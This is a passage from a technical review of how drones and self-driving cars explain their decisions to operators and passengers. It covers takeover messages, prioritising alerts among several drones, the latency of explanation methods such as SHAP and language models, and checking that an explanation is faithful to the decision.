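The design with speech did best overall, but Gundappa and colleagues ran their significance tests only on the 13 scenarios, which they selected after looking at the results. In those 13, speech with icons was significantly better than either alternative. The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection removed scenarios in which the added information had not helped. (The paper also gives exactly the same figure for beeps in both sets, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

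In five of the seven excluded scenarios, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera, an obstacle in its path and nowhere to land. Many people noticed the damage and chose to land anyway. An icon showed that landing was impossible, but the takeover request neither highlighted nor mentioned it, because it wasn't part of the reason for the takeover. In the other two scenarios, people misunderstood the landing options or didn't know how much battery they would need to reach a landing place.

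Gundappa and colleagues argue that the messages worked in the five damage scenarios because people noticed the problem. That is a fair test of whether a message gets attention, but an operator who understands the fault and still crashes the drone needed more help. The reason for a request can differ from the information needed to answer it. "Propeller damaged" gives the reason, while "Propeller damaged, can't land here" also rules out the mistake that many people made. The researchers suggest highlighting the icons relevant to the available responses, and several participants asked for hints about the solution.

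People's own ratings fit this account. With speech and icons, they felt surer that they had recognised the critical situation than with beeps alone, but they didn't find the solution significantly more obvious.

### Wording and timing in the same experiment

Using short phrases instead of a full sentence cut the spoken reason from 3.2 to 2.1 seconds, but people didn't respond any faster. Accuracy was slightly higher with full sentences, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). These results aren't a good reason to use full sentences in an emergency, because everyone had to wait for the ten-second request to end before choosing and so couldn't use the time saved by the shorter phrases.

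Highlighting each icon as the voice mentioned it didn't help either. According to the paper's abstract, this synchronised version increased response times, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.063). Accuracy was slightly lower, also not significantly. One possible reason is that the icons were lit for less time. An operator who already suspects the wind may also want to check that reading before the voice reaches it.

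People took about three seconds to choose with each design, and they ran out of time in only about 3% of trials with the first three. Gundappa and colleagues suggest that five seconds might be enough. But people had already had ten seconds to think, so they answered about 13 seconds after the first beep. They also had no other task and pressed a button instead of flying the drone. An operator who looks up from another screen would probably need longer.

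### One operator and several drones

An operator with several drones also has to judge which messages can wait. Researchers estimate how many drones one person can control with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* describes as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, it is:

**fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time**

Interaction time is how long the operator spends on a drone each time it needs attention. Activity time is how long the drone stays usefully occupied, counted from the start of that interaction. If each drone needs 15 seconds of attention every minute, one person can manage four. If an explanation takes five seconds to read and saves no time elsewhere, interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the operator can manage only three drones. If the explanation cuts interaction time to 12 seconds because the operator no longer has to search for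 the cause, the operator can manage five.

This is an upper limit, since it assumes the drones need attention one after another. Problems can coincide, for example when the same gust hits three drones. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which operators worked well with two drones on demanding tasks, but even experienced operators struggled with three or more in complex settings.

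Barr and colleagues built software that recommends what the operator should do next in a simulated search for missing people. They took a few recordings of people doing the task, generated many variations on them in simulation, and used these to train a model to predict how much each possible action would help over the rest of the mission. During a search, the software ranks the available actions, such as answering an alert or changing a drone's altitude, and shows the best ones, which the operator can ignore.

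Operators performed significantly better with this advice than in the comparison conditions. The result supports telling a busy operator what to do first, but it doesn't show that they also need the reasons. But without reasons, an operator can't tell when a recommendation is based on a mistake.

The layout of the messages mattered too. In an early version, alerts from the drones and advice from the software appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to answer the drones and often missed important advice. Barr and colleagues then put both kinds of message in one list, with a different colour for each.

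When one of their drones was highly confident that it had found a person, it stopped and waited for the operator. When it was less confident, it scanned the area again and sent a temporary alert, which the operator could check if there was time. If the second scan didn't raise its confidence, the drone dropped the alert and moved on.

Software can also take over some of the monitoring. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people watch seven-second clips of a swarm and name the colour of a drone that disappears. The task measures how many drones a person can track, but the researchers point out that a real system could often flag such a failure automatically. An operator's attention is more useful for decisions that the software can't make.

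### Brief and detailed explanations

When two drones give explanations at once, the operator may not be able to read both. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this with an emergency search display that combines a map with video from several drones. In their first design exercise, 26 students watched recorded missions with detailed explanations. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all.

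The researchers then shortened the basic explanation to an event and an action, shown next to the drone on the map. For example, an explanation would state that the drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. A larger box with video frames and further details appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold.

To test the new design, they showed 90-second recordings to 78 crowd workers with no expertise in drones and to seven people who had flown, developed or studied them. Each crowd worker watched one of five recordings, and each expert watched all five. The researchers froze the video after an explanation and asked what was happening. The table gives the results for the crowd workers.

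| What the drones reported | Was it true? | Questions about the mission answered correctly | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 23% | 66 |
| Mist | Yes | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Mist and a person, explained briefly | Only the person | 39.5% | 86 |
| Mist and a person, with details | Only the person | 32% | 84.5 |
| A fault that needed manual control, and a change of route | Yes | 49% | 74 |

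With brief explanations, 64% of the crowd workers were aware of both the mist report and the person and understood what the drones were doing about them, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that an operator who faces several events should get only the information needed for an immediate decision.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each recording averaged about 16 viewers, so a gap of 16 percentage points amounts to two or three people. The paper also reports that only 25% of those who saw the detailed version noticed the drone switch from searching to tracking, which is hard to reconcile with 48% understanding both actions. And the detailed version didn't produce a higher workload score than the brief one.

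Workload was highest for the two recordings with a false mist report and a real person, whichever explanation people saw. To check these reports, people had to look from the map to the video panel and back. Only about 20% said they had looked at the video from both drones, whereas more than 80% of those who saw a single event had checked the video or wanted to. Several complained that they couldn't match the colours on the map to those in the panel while everything was moving. Putting a picture of the supposed person in the explanation saves the operator from having to search the video panel.

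On average, the crowd workers correctly reported about four details of a mission, however many events it contained. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore suggest limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. Four is a reasonable starting point for a designer, but it is based on people who had little training and watched a recording once. An experienced operator may treat "low battery, returning" as one piece of information instead of two.

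### Explanations of false alerts

Both groups often believed wrong explanations. When a drone reported that it was tracking a person who wasn't there, five of the seven experts accepted the report. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang say that explanations made this tendency worse. Their experiment can't establish that, because every recording included an explanation, so it didn't measure how many people would have believed the drone without one.

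In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience of AI to check 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, with no explanation. A second group had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. A third group could ask a language model about the same evidence in ordinary language.

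People answered before and after using the interface, so the researchers could measure how often those who were right at first kept their answer when the software was wrong.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

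People made more correct decisions with explanations, but those who used the conversation barely beat the 70% that anyone could have reached by agreeing with every alert. Much of the improvement may therefore come from people trusting software that was usually right, rather than from telling good alerts from bad ones. If the software had been wrong more often, that trust would have made their decisions worse.

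People rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard, at 4.10 compared with 3.90. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer is easier to accept without checking the evidence. They recommend slowing people down when the software is unsure, for example by asking them to find the relevant trend in a chart before they confirm a countermeasure. That would suit their participants, who were checking alerts after the incident. An operator with seconds to respond can't study a chart and would need a single piece of evidence, such as a picture, in the message itself.

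Showing evidence only when the drone's confidence is low doesn't solve the problem either, because the operator then sees no evidence for errors made with high confidence. In the recording with brief explanations, the drone reported non-existent mist with high confidence, so the display left out the details that might have exposed the mistake. When a false report could do serious harm, the display should show the evidence regardless of the drone's confidence.

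### Drones near an airport

Operators near an airport may have to supervise drones that share airspace with crewed aircraft. In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) of Delft University of Technology asked what such a supervisor would want to know. They imagined an automated system that plans routes for all the drones around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. In their main example, a drone carrying medical supplies between two hospitals has to cross the approach to a runway just as an aircraft is about to land.

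Zou and Borst distinguish operational transparency from engineering transparency. Operational transparency covers the new route, its purpose and its expected outcome, such as how close the drone will come to another aircraft. Engineering transparency covers how the software found the route, including the alternatives it explored and the score it gave each one. Both draw on the physical limits and rules of the airspace.

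Twelve air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts rated the usefulness of 20 kinds of information in a questionnaire. Both groups found operational information significantly more useful than engineering information. They wanted to know where and when the drone would come closest to the aircraft, and most had little use for details of how the software searched for a route. They rated engineering information more useful than in the other scenarios when the software failed to find any route, because they wanted to know what had gone wrong. They rated it even less useful in a scenario with many drones, because they feared having too much to read.

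A display can explain without words why the software rejected an option by showing the drone's physical limits. Zou and Borst propose drawing the area that a drone can reach with its remaining battery in the current wind, so the supervisor can see if a rejected detour was out of range. This is quicker to understand than a battery percentage, which the supervisor would have to convert into a distance.

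Drone experts liked to see the probability that a drone would come too close to an aircraft. Some controllers objected that they don't work with probabilities, and that they increase the distance if it looks too small. A message for controllers might therefore give the expected distance first.

Controllers and drone experts also differed in how they wanted to intervene. More than half of each group preferred to control the drones directly, but in the complex scenario controllers leaned towards closing off part of the airspace, while drone experts still preferred direct control. An explanation should end with choices that the operator's controls allow.

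The participants gave these opinions without ever using the system, and some changed their minds after just seeing pictures of the proposed displays. In the complex scenario, controllers rated the information as more useful after seeing the pictures than after reading the written descriptions, while drone experts rated it as less useful.

Zou and Borst also describe three European projects on software that advises controllers how to keep crewed aircraft apart. In ARTIMATION, controllers could see the proposed solution alone, a heat map of the options the software had explored, or a step-by-step account of the solution and its alternatives. They preferred the solution alone because of time pressure, and thought the explanations would be more useful in training. In MAHALO, controllers accepted advice more readily when it matched their own way of working than when it came with more explanation.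 In TAPAS, tables of suggested actions and their expected results seemed to be enough for controllers to develop trust.

All three projects suggest putting the recommended manoeuvre first when a collision is possible. But they mostly concern what controllers preferred or accepted, and controllers can readily accept bad advice that resembles their own habits. The controllers were also experts at judging a manoeuvre by its outcome. The untrained participants in Gundappa and colleagues' experiment often couldn't do that, even when they knew the cause of the problem.

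### Which drone should explain itself first?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by how uncertain a drone's action is and how serious its consequences could be, with anything that could jeopardise the mission first. Their rule leaves out how long each drone can wait. A serious problem that can wait three minutes shouldn't delay a smaller one that the operator has to deal with in ten seconds.

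The following procedure also accounts for the time available. It combines findings from the studies above with ordinary scheduling, but none of those studies tested the whole procedure.

1. **Gain time.** Each drone with a problem first does whatever is safe without the operator, such as hovering or slowing down.
2. **Set aside reports that need no decision.** These appear as short labels beside the drones on the map.
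3. **Work out the latest start for each decision.** This is the time until harm, minus the time for the operator to understand and choose, the link delays and the manoeuvre.
4. **Let a drone act alone if its latest start has already passed.** It follows its emergency plan and explains afterwards.
5. **Take the remaining drones in order of latest start.** If the operator can't reach them all in time, the decision that could prevent the most harm goes first, and the others fall back on their emergency plans.
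6. **Recalculate whenever something changes.** A new message interrupts the current one only if waiting would make it too late and the harm is greater.

Suppose that five drones report at the same moment, and that the operator needs ten seconds for each decision. The times are invented.

| Drone | Situation | Time until harm | Link delays and manoeuvre | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another aircraft is approaching | 6 s | 3 s | Already passed |
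| 2 | The battery is failing and the drone needs a landing place | 30 s | 8 s | 12 s |
| 3 | Wind is pushing the drone towards a mast | 45 s | 10 s | 25 s |
| 4 | The drone may have found a missing person and is hovering | 240 s | 5 s | 225 s |
| 5 | The drone has slowed down for mist | No decision needed | – | – |

Drone 1 avoids the aircraft by itself, because the operator couldn't answer in time. Drone 2's explanation comes first, drone 3's follows after ten seconds and drone 4's after twenty. Drone 5 gets a label on the map. The missing person may matter more than either drone ahead of drone 4 in the queue, but a twenty-second wait does little harm compared with losing a drone over people's heads. If the person were in a river, the time until harm would be much shorter and drone 4 would move up.

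If the wind were stronger and drone 3 had only 28 seconds, its latest start would be 8 seconds. The operator would then deal with drone 3 first and could still turn to drone 2 after 10 seconds, two seconds before drone 2's latest start. Ranking by seriousness alone might put drone 2 first and lose drone 3. If drone 2 also had only 28 seconds, its latest start would be 10 seconds, leaving no margin for a slow answer. The software should therefore prepare an emergency landing for drone 2 while the operator deals with drone 3.

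The ten-second estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. An operator who has just been watching another drone has to find the right one and work out where it is, and a tired operator will take longer. A designer should measure how long slow responses take in training and use that figure instead of the average.

The message for drone 2 could be "Drone 2, battery failing. People on the pitch. Approve landing in the car park?" At 150 words a minute, this takes 5.6 seconds to say and leaves the operator 4.4 seconds to choose. It identifies the drone, gives the reason for landing, rules out the pitch as the obvious but wrong place to land, and ends with the decision the operator has to make. A live picture of the car park should appear beside the message, even if the software reports high confidence that the car park is empty.

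## Producing the explanation without delaying control

Most experiments use explanations prepared in advance, but a vehicle on the road has to generate its own. The processor that does this may also have to compute a new plan every 100 milliseconds.

Producing an explanation delays the vehicle's reactions only if it is part of the critical path, the chain of steps that must finish before the vehicle can act. If a method adds 60 milliseconds to this path, the car brakes 60 milliseconds later. A method that runs outside the path can take two seconds without affecting the braking, although its message may come too late to help anyone.

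How long an explanation takes depends largely on how many times the method has to rerun the vehicle's planning network. In the hypothetical examples below, each run takes 20 milliseconds and the runs happen one at a time. A graphics processor (GPU) can do many runs in parallel, which shortens these times but leaves less capacity for computing the next plan.

### Rules and templates

Before a car plans a manoeuvre, its perception software usually lists the objects around it, with their types, positions and speeds. Rules can search this list for a cause and put it into a prepared sentence. For the deer in the forest, the steps might be:

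1. The software notices that the new plan slows the car down.
2. A rule looks for objects whose predicted path crosses the car's within four seconds, and finds the deer.
3. The software fills in the template "[Object] on the [side]" to get "Deer on the right".
4. The car plays recordings of these words.

Checking a few dozen objects typically takes less than a millisecond and doesn't require running the planning network again. Templates also give each message a known length, so a designer can confirm in advance that it fits the time budget.

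*GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) used such rules in building an experimental driving system at Munich University of Applied Sciences. The rules compared the labelled objects in recorded scenes with the map and the car's motion to identify what the car was reacting to, then filled in a sentence. The researchers trained a language model on these sentences, but a car could apply similar rules to the objects it detects during a drive.

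Rules cover only the situations their author anticipated. A car that encounters a mattress on the motorway may have no template more specific than "Obstacle ahead". The rules above also choose the cause by geometry, so if a neural network planned the braking, they may name the deer as the cause when the network reacted to something else.

### Saliency maps

To mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the network, the software first picks one number from the network's output, such as the planned speed in one second's time. It then calculates how much that number would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

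**importance of pixel p = |∂y / ∂xₚ|**

Here y is the planned speed and xₚ is the brightness of pixel p. The software computes the values for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network from the output to the image. This backward pass takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary run, so it adds about 40 milliseconds in the example.

Another way to make the map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and see how the plan changes. This works without access to the network's internals, but it is much slower. With a grid of 20 by 15 patches, the network has to run 300 times, which takes six seconds.

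The map then takes time to interpret. A bright patch over a cyclist shows that this part of the image mattered, but not whether the network predicted that the cyclist would turn. A developer can study the patch after the drive, but a driver with five seconds doesn't have time, so the software would have to find the detected object under the brightest patch and put its name in a template.

### Feature attribution with SHAP

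Feature attribution divides a decision among the inputs that led to it. A common method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players according to what each of them contributed. For an input i, the share is:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the network's output when it has only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The first bracket weights the groups so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

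Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared for a pedestrian on a wet road. It would brake at 3 with only the pedestrian, at 1 with only the wet road, and not at all without either. The pedestrian adds 3 on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, an average of 3.5. The wet road adds 1 without the pedestrian and 2 with the pedestrian, an average of 1.5. The two averages add up to the full 5, and a template could turn them into "Braking mainly for a pedestrian".

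The number of groups doubles with each extra input. Ten inputs require 1,024 runs of the network, or about 20 seconds, and twenty inputs require over a million runs, or almost six hours. Sampling 200 of the groups takes four seconds, but the shares are then estimates that vary between samples. Some kinds of model, such as decision trees, allow much faster exact calculations.

Designers can also reduce the number of inputs by treating each detected object as one input instead of using thousands of pixels. A scene with five objects then needs 32 runs, or 0.64 seconds. Designers still have to decide what replaces a removed object, such as a pedestrian, because the network always needs a complete image as input. The software might paint in an empty road or use an average scene, and the choice affects each object's share.

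### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "Without the oncoming car, this car would overtake." The software looks for the smallest such change:

**minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)**

To explain a decision, the software can look for the smallest change to the present situation that would have led to a different one. With twelve detected objects, it can remove one at a time and rerun the planning network, which takes 0.24 seconds for all twelve. If two oncoming cars each block the overtaking manoeuvre, removing only one doesn't change the decision. The software then has to try all 66 pairs, which brings the total to about 1.6 seconds. The software also needs limits on what it may change, or it could propose a situation that can't occur, such as a lorry inside a building.

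A planner that compares alternatives has already computed much of what an explanation needs. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based planner called RAD that generates many possible paths, including lane changes, and scores each on criteria such as collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress and comfort. When a passenger asks why the car isn't overtaking, software could look up the best overtaking path and report which score ruled it out. Ghosh and colleagues designed the scores for driving, but software could reuse them this way without running the planner again.

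### Language models

A language model writes a sentence one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first processes the scene, then makes another pass for each token, because each one depends on those before it. A cache of earlier results saves it from processing the whole scene again. The time for a sentence is:

**time to first token + further tokens × time per token**

On one RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, GridDriver produces a plan in 32.7 milliseconds and the first token of an explanation 0.1 milliseconds later. Each further token takes about 12 milliseconds, so ten more bring the total to 152.8 milliseconds, close to the mean of 153 that Winter and colleagues measured for a sentence. A sentence of 32 tokens, the longest in the training data, would take about 0.4 seconds.

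Faster planning only slightly reduces the time needed to produce an explanation. Winter and colleagues used three software optimisations to cut planning time by 42%, from 56.0 to 32.7 milliseconds, but the mean sentence time fell by only 9%, from 168 to 153 milliseconds. The optimisations didn't change the wording of any of the 237 explanations they compared. Generating tokens takes most of the time, so using fewer words is an effective way to reduce it.

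### Plan first, write later

GridDriver combines the views from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. It divides this map into 324 patches and gives them to a 1.7-billion-parameter language model along with a navigation instruction, followed by a special planning token. A small network then uses the model's internal state at that token to compute six points that the car should pass through over the next three seconds.

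On the research car, the work is split between two GPUs:

1. The first GPU turns the camera images into the map.
2. The language model on the second GPU produces the plan and the first token of the sentence.
3. The software publishes the plan without waiting for the rest of the sentence.
4. The second GPU adds tokens one by one while the first GPU processes the next images.
5. When the next map is ready, the second GPU computes a new plan before continuing the sentence.
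6. The software publishes the finished sentence with the time of the images it describes.

New images arrive every 100 milliseconds, and the sentence is ready two frames later, 200 to 300 milliseconds after the images it is based on. That is longer than the 153 milliseconds in the test on one GPU, but the plans don't have to wait for the sentence. But if the GPU can't interrupt a token it has started, the next plan may be up to 12 milliseconds late.

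The complete system produced 9.4 plans a second, although 32.7 milliseconds per plan would allow about 30. Winter and colleagues attribute the remaining delay to scheduling and to moving, preparing and synchronising the sensor data. They prevent a backlog by discarding old images. The system ran during real city driving but didn't steer the car, so the test shows that the computer can keep up, but not whether the plans are safe to follow.

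The same internal state also controls 18 icons, such as those for yielding or following another vehicle. The icons need no tokens, and the car can play recorded speech when one appears. Winter and colleagues keep each finished sentence on the screen for at least two seconds to reduce flicker. They report that frequent sentences and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger. In this system, the passenger's attention therefore limits the number of explanations more than the processor does.

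### When the plan waits for the text

Ghosh and colleagues also built LAD, a planner based on a smaller language model with 0.6 billion parameters. LAD can produce a plan immediately or first write some text, which becomes part of the input for planning. On an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, a plan takes 43 milliseconds without text, 102 with up to ten tokens of text and 222 with up to forty.

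At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.8 metres in the extra 59 milliseconds it takes to generate a short text, and 2.5 metres in the extra 179 milliseconds for a longer one. LAD's software can insert the planning token at any point and get a usable plan, so a safety monitor could cut off the text in an emergency. In the experiments, however, the researchers fixed the token limit in advance, so the results don't show how well a car would adjust it as a hazard approached.

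Writing the reasoning before planning is attractive because it can improve the plan. Ghosh and colleagues raised their planner's score on difficult simulated scenarios from 68.90 to 70.77 by adding a language model and training it on questions and answers about driving. The gain came from training with language, so it doesn't show that the car drives better when it writes text while driving. GridDriver can also write before it plans, and tests with altered text showed that the wording then affects the plan.

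The figures for GridDriver and LAD are not directly comparable. GridDriver's 32.7 milliseconds include processing camera images, while LAD starts from a map and a list of objects that other software has already produced. The two teams also used different graphics cards.

### Writing on selected frames

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a car that generates text before it acts needs to do so every time. They tested SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, on 220 simulated routes. Its text clearly improved the driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest.

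The researchers then added a gate, a very small network that turns text on or off for each frame based on SimLingo's internal state. To train it, they drove about 400 other routes repeatedly with and without text, and labelled the places where text helped. The gate turned text on for about 21% of frames. The car successfully completed 76.2% of routes, up from 67.3%, and the mean time per frame fell from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds. Simpler rules, such as writing only above a certain speed, achieved success rates of at most about 72%.

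The mean of 0.55 seconds averages slow frames with fast ones. If a frame with text still takes 1.4 seconds, a frame without it takes about 0.32 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 19 metres during a slow frame. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the gate makes the timing uneven and doesn't reduce the maximum frame time. Engineers have to design for that maximum because a hazard may appear in a frame for which the model is writing text.

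The gate turns text on where it helps the car to drive, which is not necessarily where a passenger would want an explanation. A passenger may be most puzzled when the car stops at a green light, but if SimLingo handles such stops equally well without text, there is no reason for the gate to turn it on.

### Explaining logged frames

In *RT-VLA*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) separate driving and language more strictly. They trained a small model to imitate SimLingo, with one branch for driving and another for language. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the driving branch takes 34.48 milliseconds per frame. With language, the total is 196 milliseconds, compared with the 1,544 milliseconds they measured for SimLingo with language.

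During the drive, only the driving branch runs, and the car logs its camera images. After a failure, engineers give the frames from before it to the language branch, which generates comments on the scene and the intended manoeuvre. In one example, the comments describe a car that slows down behind another vehicle but doesn't stop in time. Storing the images is the only extra work during the drive. But the branch that generates the comments didn't choose the manoeuvre, and the comments come too late for anyone to act on them. They suit an investigator, or perhaps a passenger who wants to know what happened once the car has stopped.

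In one simulated attempt to leave a parking space, the small model was moving round the vehicle ahead after 1.5 seconds, while SimLingo took 27.5 seconds to reach a similar stage. Huang and colleagues blame SimLingo's slow computation. Over all 220 routes, though, the driving scores were almost the same, at 85.19 for the small model and 85.07 for SimLingo. The benchmark's score may therefore barely penalise slow computation, which would make it a poor test of whether language delays control.

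| System | Plan alone | With text | Does the plan wait for the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridDriver | 32.7 ms | 153 ms for a mean sentence | No |
| LAD | 43 ms | 102 ms with up to 10 tokens | Yes, when text is on |
| SimLingo with BLUE's gate | About 0.32 s (estimate) | About 1.4 s | Yes, on about 21% of frames |
| RT-VLA | 34.48 ms | 196 ms | No, if language runs after the drive |

### Methods that take seconds

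Some methods are too slow for any control cycle. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that helps a person inspect computer parts. The robot stores facts about each inspection in an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relationships. When someone wants to compare two inspections, software retrieves the relevant facts as a long, repetitive text, and a language model with 20 billion parameters shortens it.

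The ontology gives the language model recorded facts, which should make it invent less. But the whole process takes about 10 to 20 seconds, according to informal measurements on a computer with an RTX 3090. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues consider this acceptable for explanations given after the event and expect smaller models to be faster. The factory parts stay on their tray during the delay, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 140 to 280 metres.

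General-purpose AI models also take seconds to choose a driving command. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four of them to a Toyota Corolla in a car park, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. The models could request camera images and send steering and speed commands, each with a short written reason. This table gives the median time between a model's previous request or command and its next driving command. The distances are calculated for comparison and assume a much higher speed than the car's speed in the test.

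| Model | Median time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 68 m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 75 m |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 174 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 308 m |

These times cover choosing a command as well as writing the reason, so they can't show how long an explanation alone would take. They also depend on the software that connected each model to the car, and each model had only one trial of up to three attempts. But they do show that commands can be out of date when they have to wait for slow reasoning. The car typically moved about four metres between taking the last picture Astra received and carrying out Astra's command. Fable sent its last command, a gentle right turn, 20 seconds after its last picture, and the safety driver had to brake with the car facing a planted island.

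Ramabadran and colleagues' software at first compensated for the delay by adjusting each path to the car's new position, but they found that this only hid the problem. In the final version, every response includes the time and the age of the image, each new command replaces the old one, and the car brakes when a command expires. The same principles would work for explanations. A message should carry the time of the scene it describes, replace any older message on the subject, and expire.

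### Drones and smaller computers

Drone designers can't reuse the timings for cars. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts, which is more than many small drones use to hover, and its cooling and battery would add weight. On a processor the drone can carry, the same language model would run more slowly or might not fit in memory. Designers have to measure each method again on the drone's own computer while it is also flying the drone.

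A simple network for collision avoidance may leave time for an explanation. Suppose a drone steers by eight distance sensors and one run of its network takes a millisecond. An exact SHAP calculation needs 256 runs, one for each subset of the sensors, and takes about a quarter of a second. The result could support the message "Turned left, mainly because of an obstacle at front right". If the network instead uses a camera image with 300 patches, there are too many subsets for an exact calculation, and the drone would need to use a saliency map or run only a sample of the subsets.

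A drone can also send the operator's computer on the ground short codes for its action, the object it detected and its confidence. The operator's computer then turns the codes into a sentence, which leaves very little extra work for the drone's computer. But the operator has to wait for the radio link and gets no explanation if the link fails, so the drone should also log the codes on board.

Some explanations can be produced before take-off, when there is no control to delay. *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues, 2025) describes software that plans drone routes over a city from a map and airspace rules written in probabilistic logic. The software estimates how likely a route is to comply with the rules. If it refuses clearance, it can show which mission settings, such as the pilot's licence or the time of day, affected the decision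 most, and search for better ones. An operator who learns before the flight why a short route over a park is unavailable won't need that explanation when the drone takes a longer route.

### Keeping language out of the critical path

The following order of work combines ideas from these systems, though none of the studies tested all of it together:

1. Compute the plan and send it to the controls.
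2. Save a record of the moment, with the time, the detected objects, the plan and any alternatives that the planner scored.
3. If the person has to act, give a tone, an icon or a recorded phrase immediately, without waiting for a language model.
4. Decide whether a sentence is worth writing, based on what the person can see and would find surprising.
5. Write the sentence from the record on a separate processor, or in the time left in each control cycle.
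6. Set a deadline for the sentence. If the language model misses it, use a template or say nothing.
7. Compare the record with the present scene before speaking. If the cause has gone, discard the sentence.
8. Keep the record for slower methods to use after the journey.

In the forest, the car would start braking and play a recording of "Deer on the right." Meanwhile, a language model could write a fuller sentence for the passenger. If the deer ran off before the sentence was ready, the car would discard it. If the passenger later asked why the car hadn't swerved, a counterfactual search could spend two seconds searching the saved record without affecting the driving.

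If a language model uses the current scene to explain an earlier decision, the road may now be empty and the model may produce a false cause. Using data recorded at the time of the decision avoids that mistake, but the explanation then describes the past, so the car has to compare the record with the current scene before giving it.

### Why faster generation doesn't shorten listening

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h says, "Slowing for the cyclist ahead on the left." The sentence has eight words, which take 3.2 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed and starts speaking as soon as the full sentence is ready.

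| Time to generate the sentence | Distance travelled before speech starts | Age of the scene when speech ends | Total distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded sentence) | 0 m | 3.2 s | 44 m |
| 153 ms | 2.1 m | 3.35 s | 47 m |
| 10 s | 139 m | 13.2 s | 183 m |
| 20 s | 278 m | 23.2 s | 322 m |

Reducing the language model's generation time from 10 seconds to 153 milliseconds means the explanation starts before the car passes the cyclist. Generating the message instantly would reduce the distance the car travels before the message ends by only another 2.1 metres, while shortening the message to "Cyclist ahead, left" saves two seconds of speech, or 28 metres.

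Speaking each word as soon as the model writes it doesn't help much either. A word takes about 400 milliseconds to say and a token about 12 milliseconds to write, so the model would finish the sentence while the first word was still being spoken. Speech would start about a tenth of a second sooner, but the car couldn't check the whole sentence before the driver heard any of it.

The explanations by Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues show the same limit on a larger scale. At a medium level of detail, their language model cut the average text from 742 words to 105, which reduced the listening time from almost five minutes to 42 seconds. Generating the text took up to 20 seconds, and a faster computer would shorten only that wait, not the listening time.

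The scene will be more than three seconds old when the sentence ends, so the car should mention facts that will still be true by then. At 9.4 plans a second, it will have made about 31 new plans since the one it is explaining. "Braking gently" may no longer be correct after the first few, but the cyclist will probably still be on the left.

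## Checking that the explanation matches the decision

An explanation that arrives in time can still be wrong. Suppose a car in the forest slows down and says, "Slowing for the deer on the right." This explanation can be wrong in three ways.

| Property | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | There is a deer on the right | The object is a tree stump |
| Consistency | The car plans to slow down | The planned speed stays the same |
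| Faithfulness | The deer made the software slow the car | The software reacted to a shadow and ignored the deer |

A passenger can't tell if the software reacted to the shadow, because they see a deer and feel the car slowing, and both fit the explanation. If it did, the car may brake for another shadow on an empty road or fail to brake for the next deer.

An explanation can be true and consistent with the action without being faithful, because a scene often contains several possible reasons for the same action. A car at a junction may have a red light, a pedestrian and a stopped van in front of it. "Stopping for the light", "Stopping for the pedestrian" and "Stopping for the van" are all true and consistent with stopping. To find out what the software responded to, someone has to change the scene, or the software's representation of it, and see whether the decision changes.

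A faithful explanation can also be false. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. If the car had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", it would have reported the real cause, and a passenger who knew the road could have seen at once that the limit was wrong and intervened.

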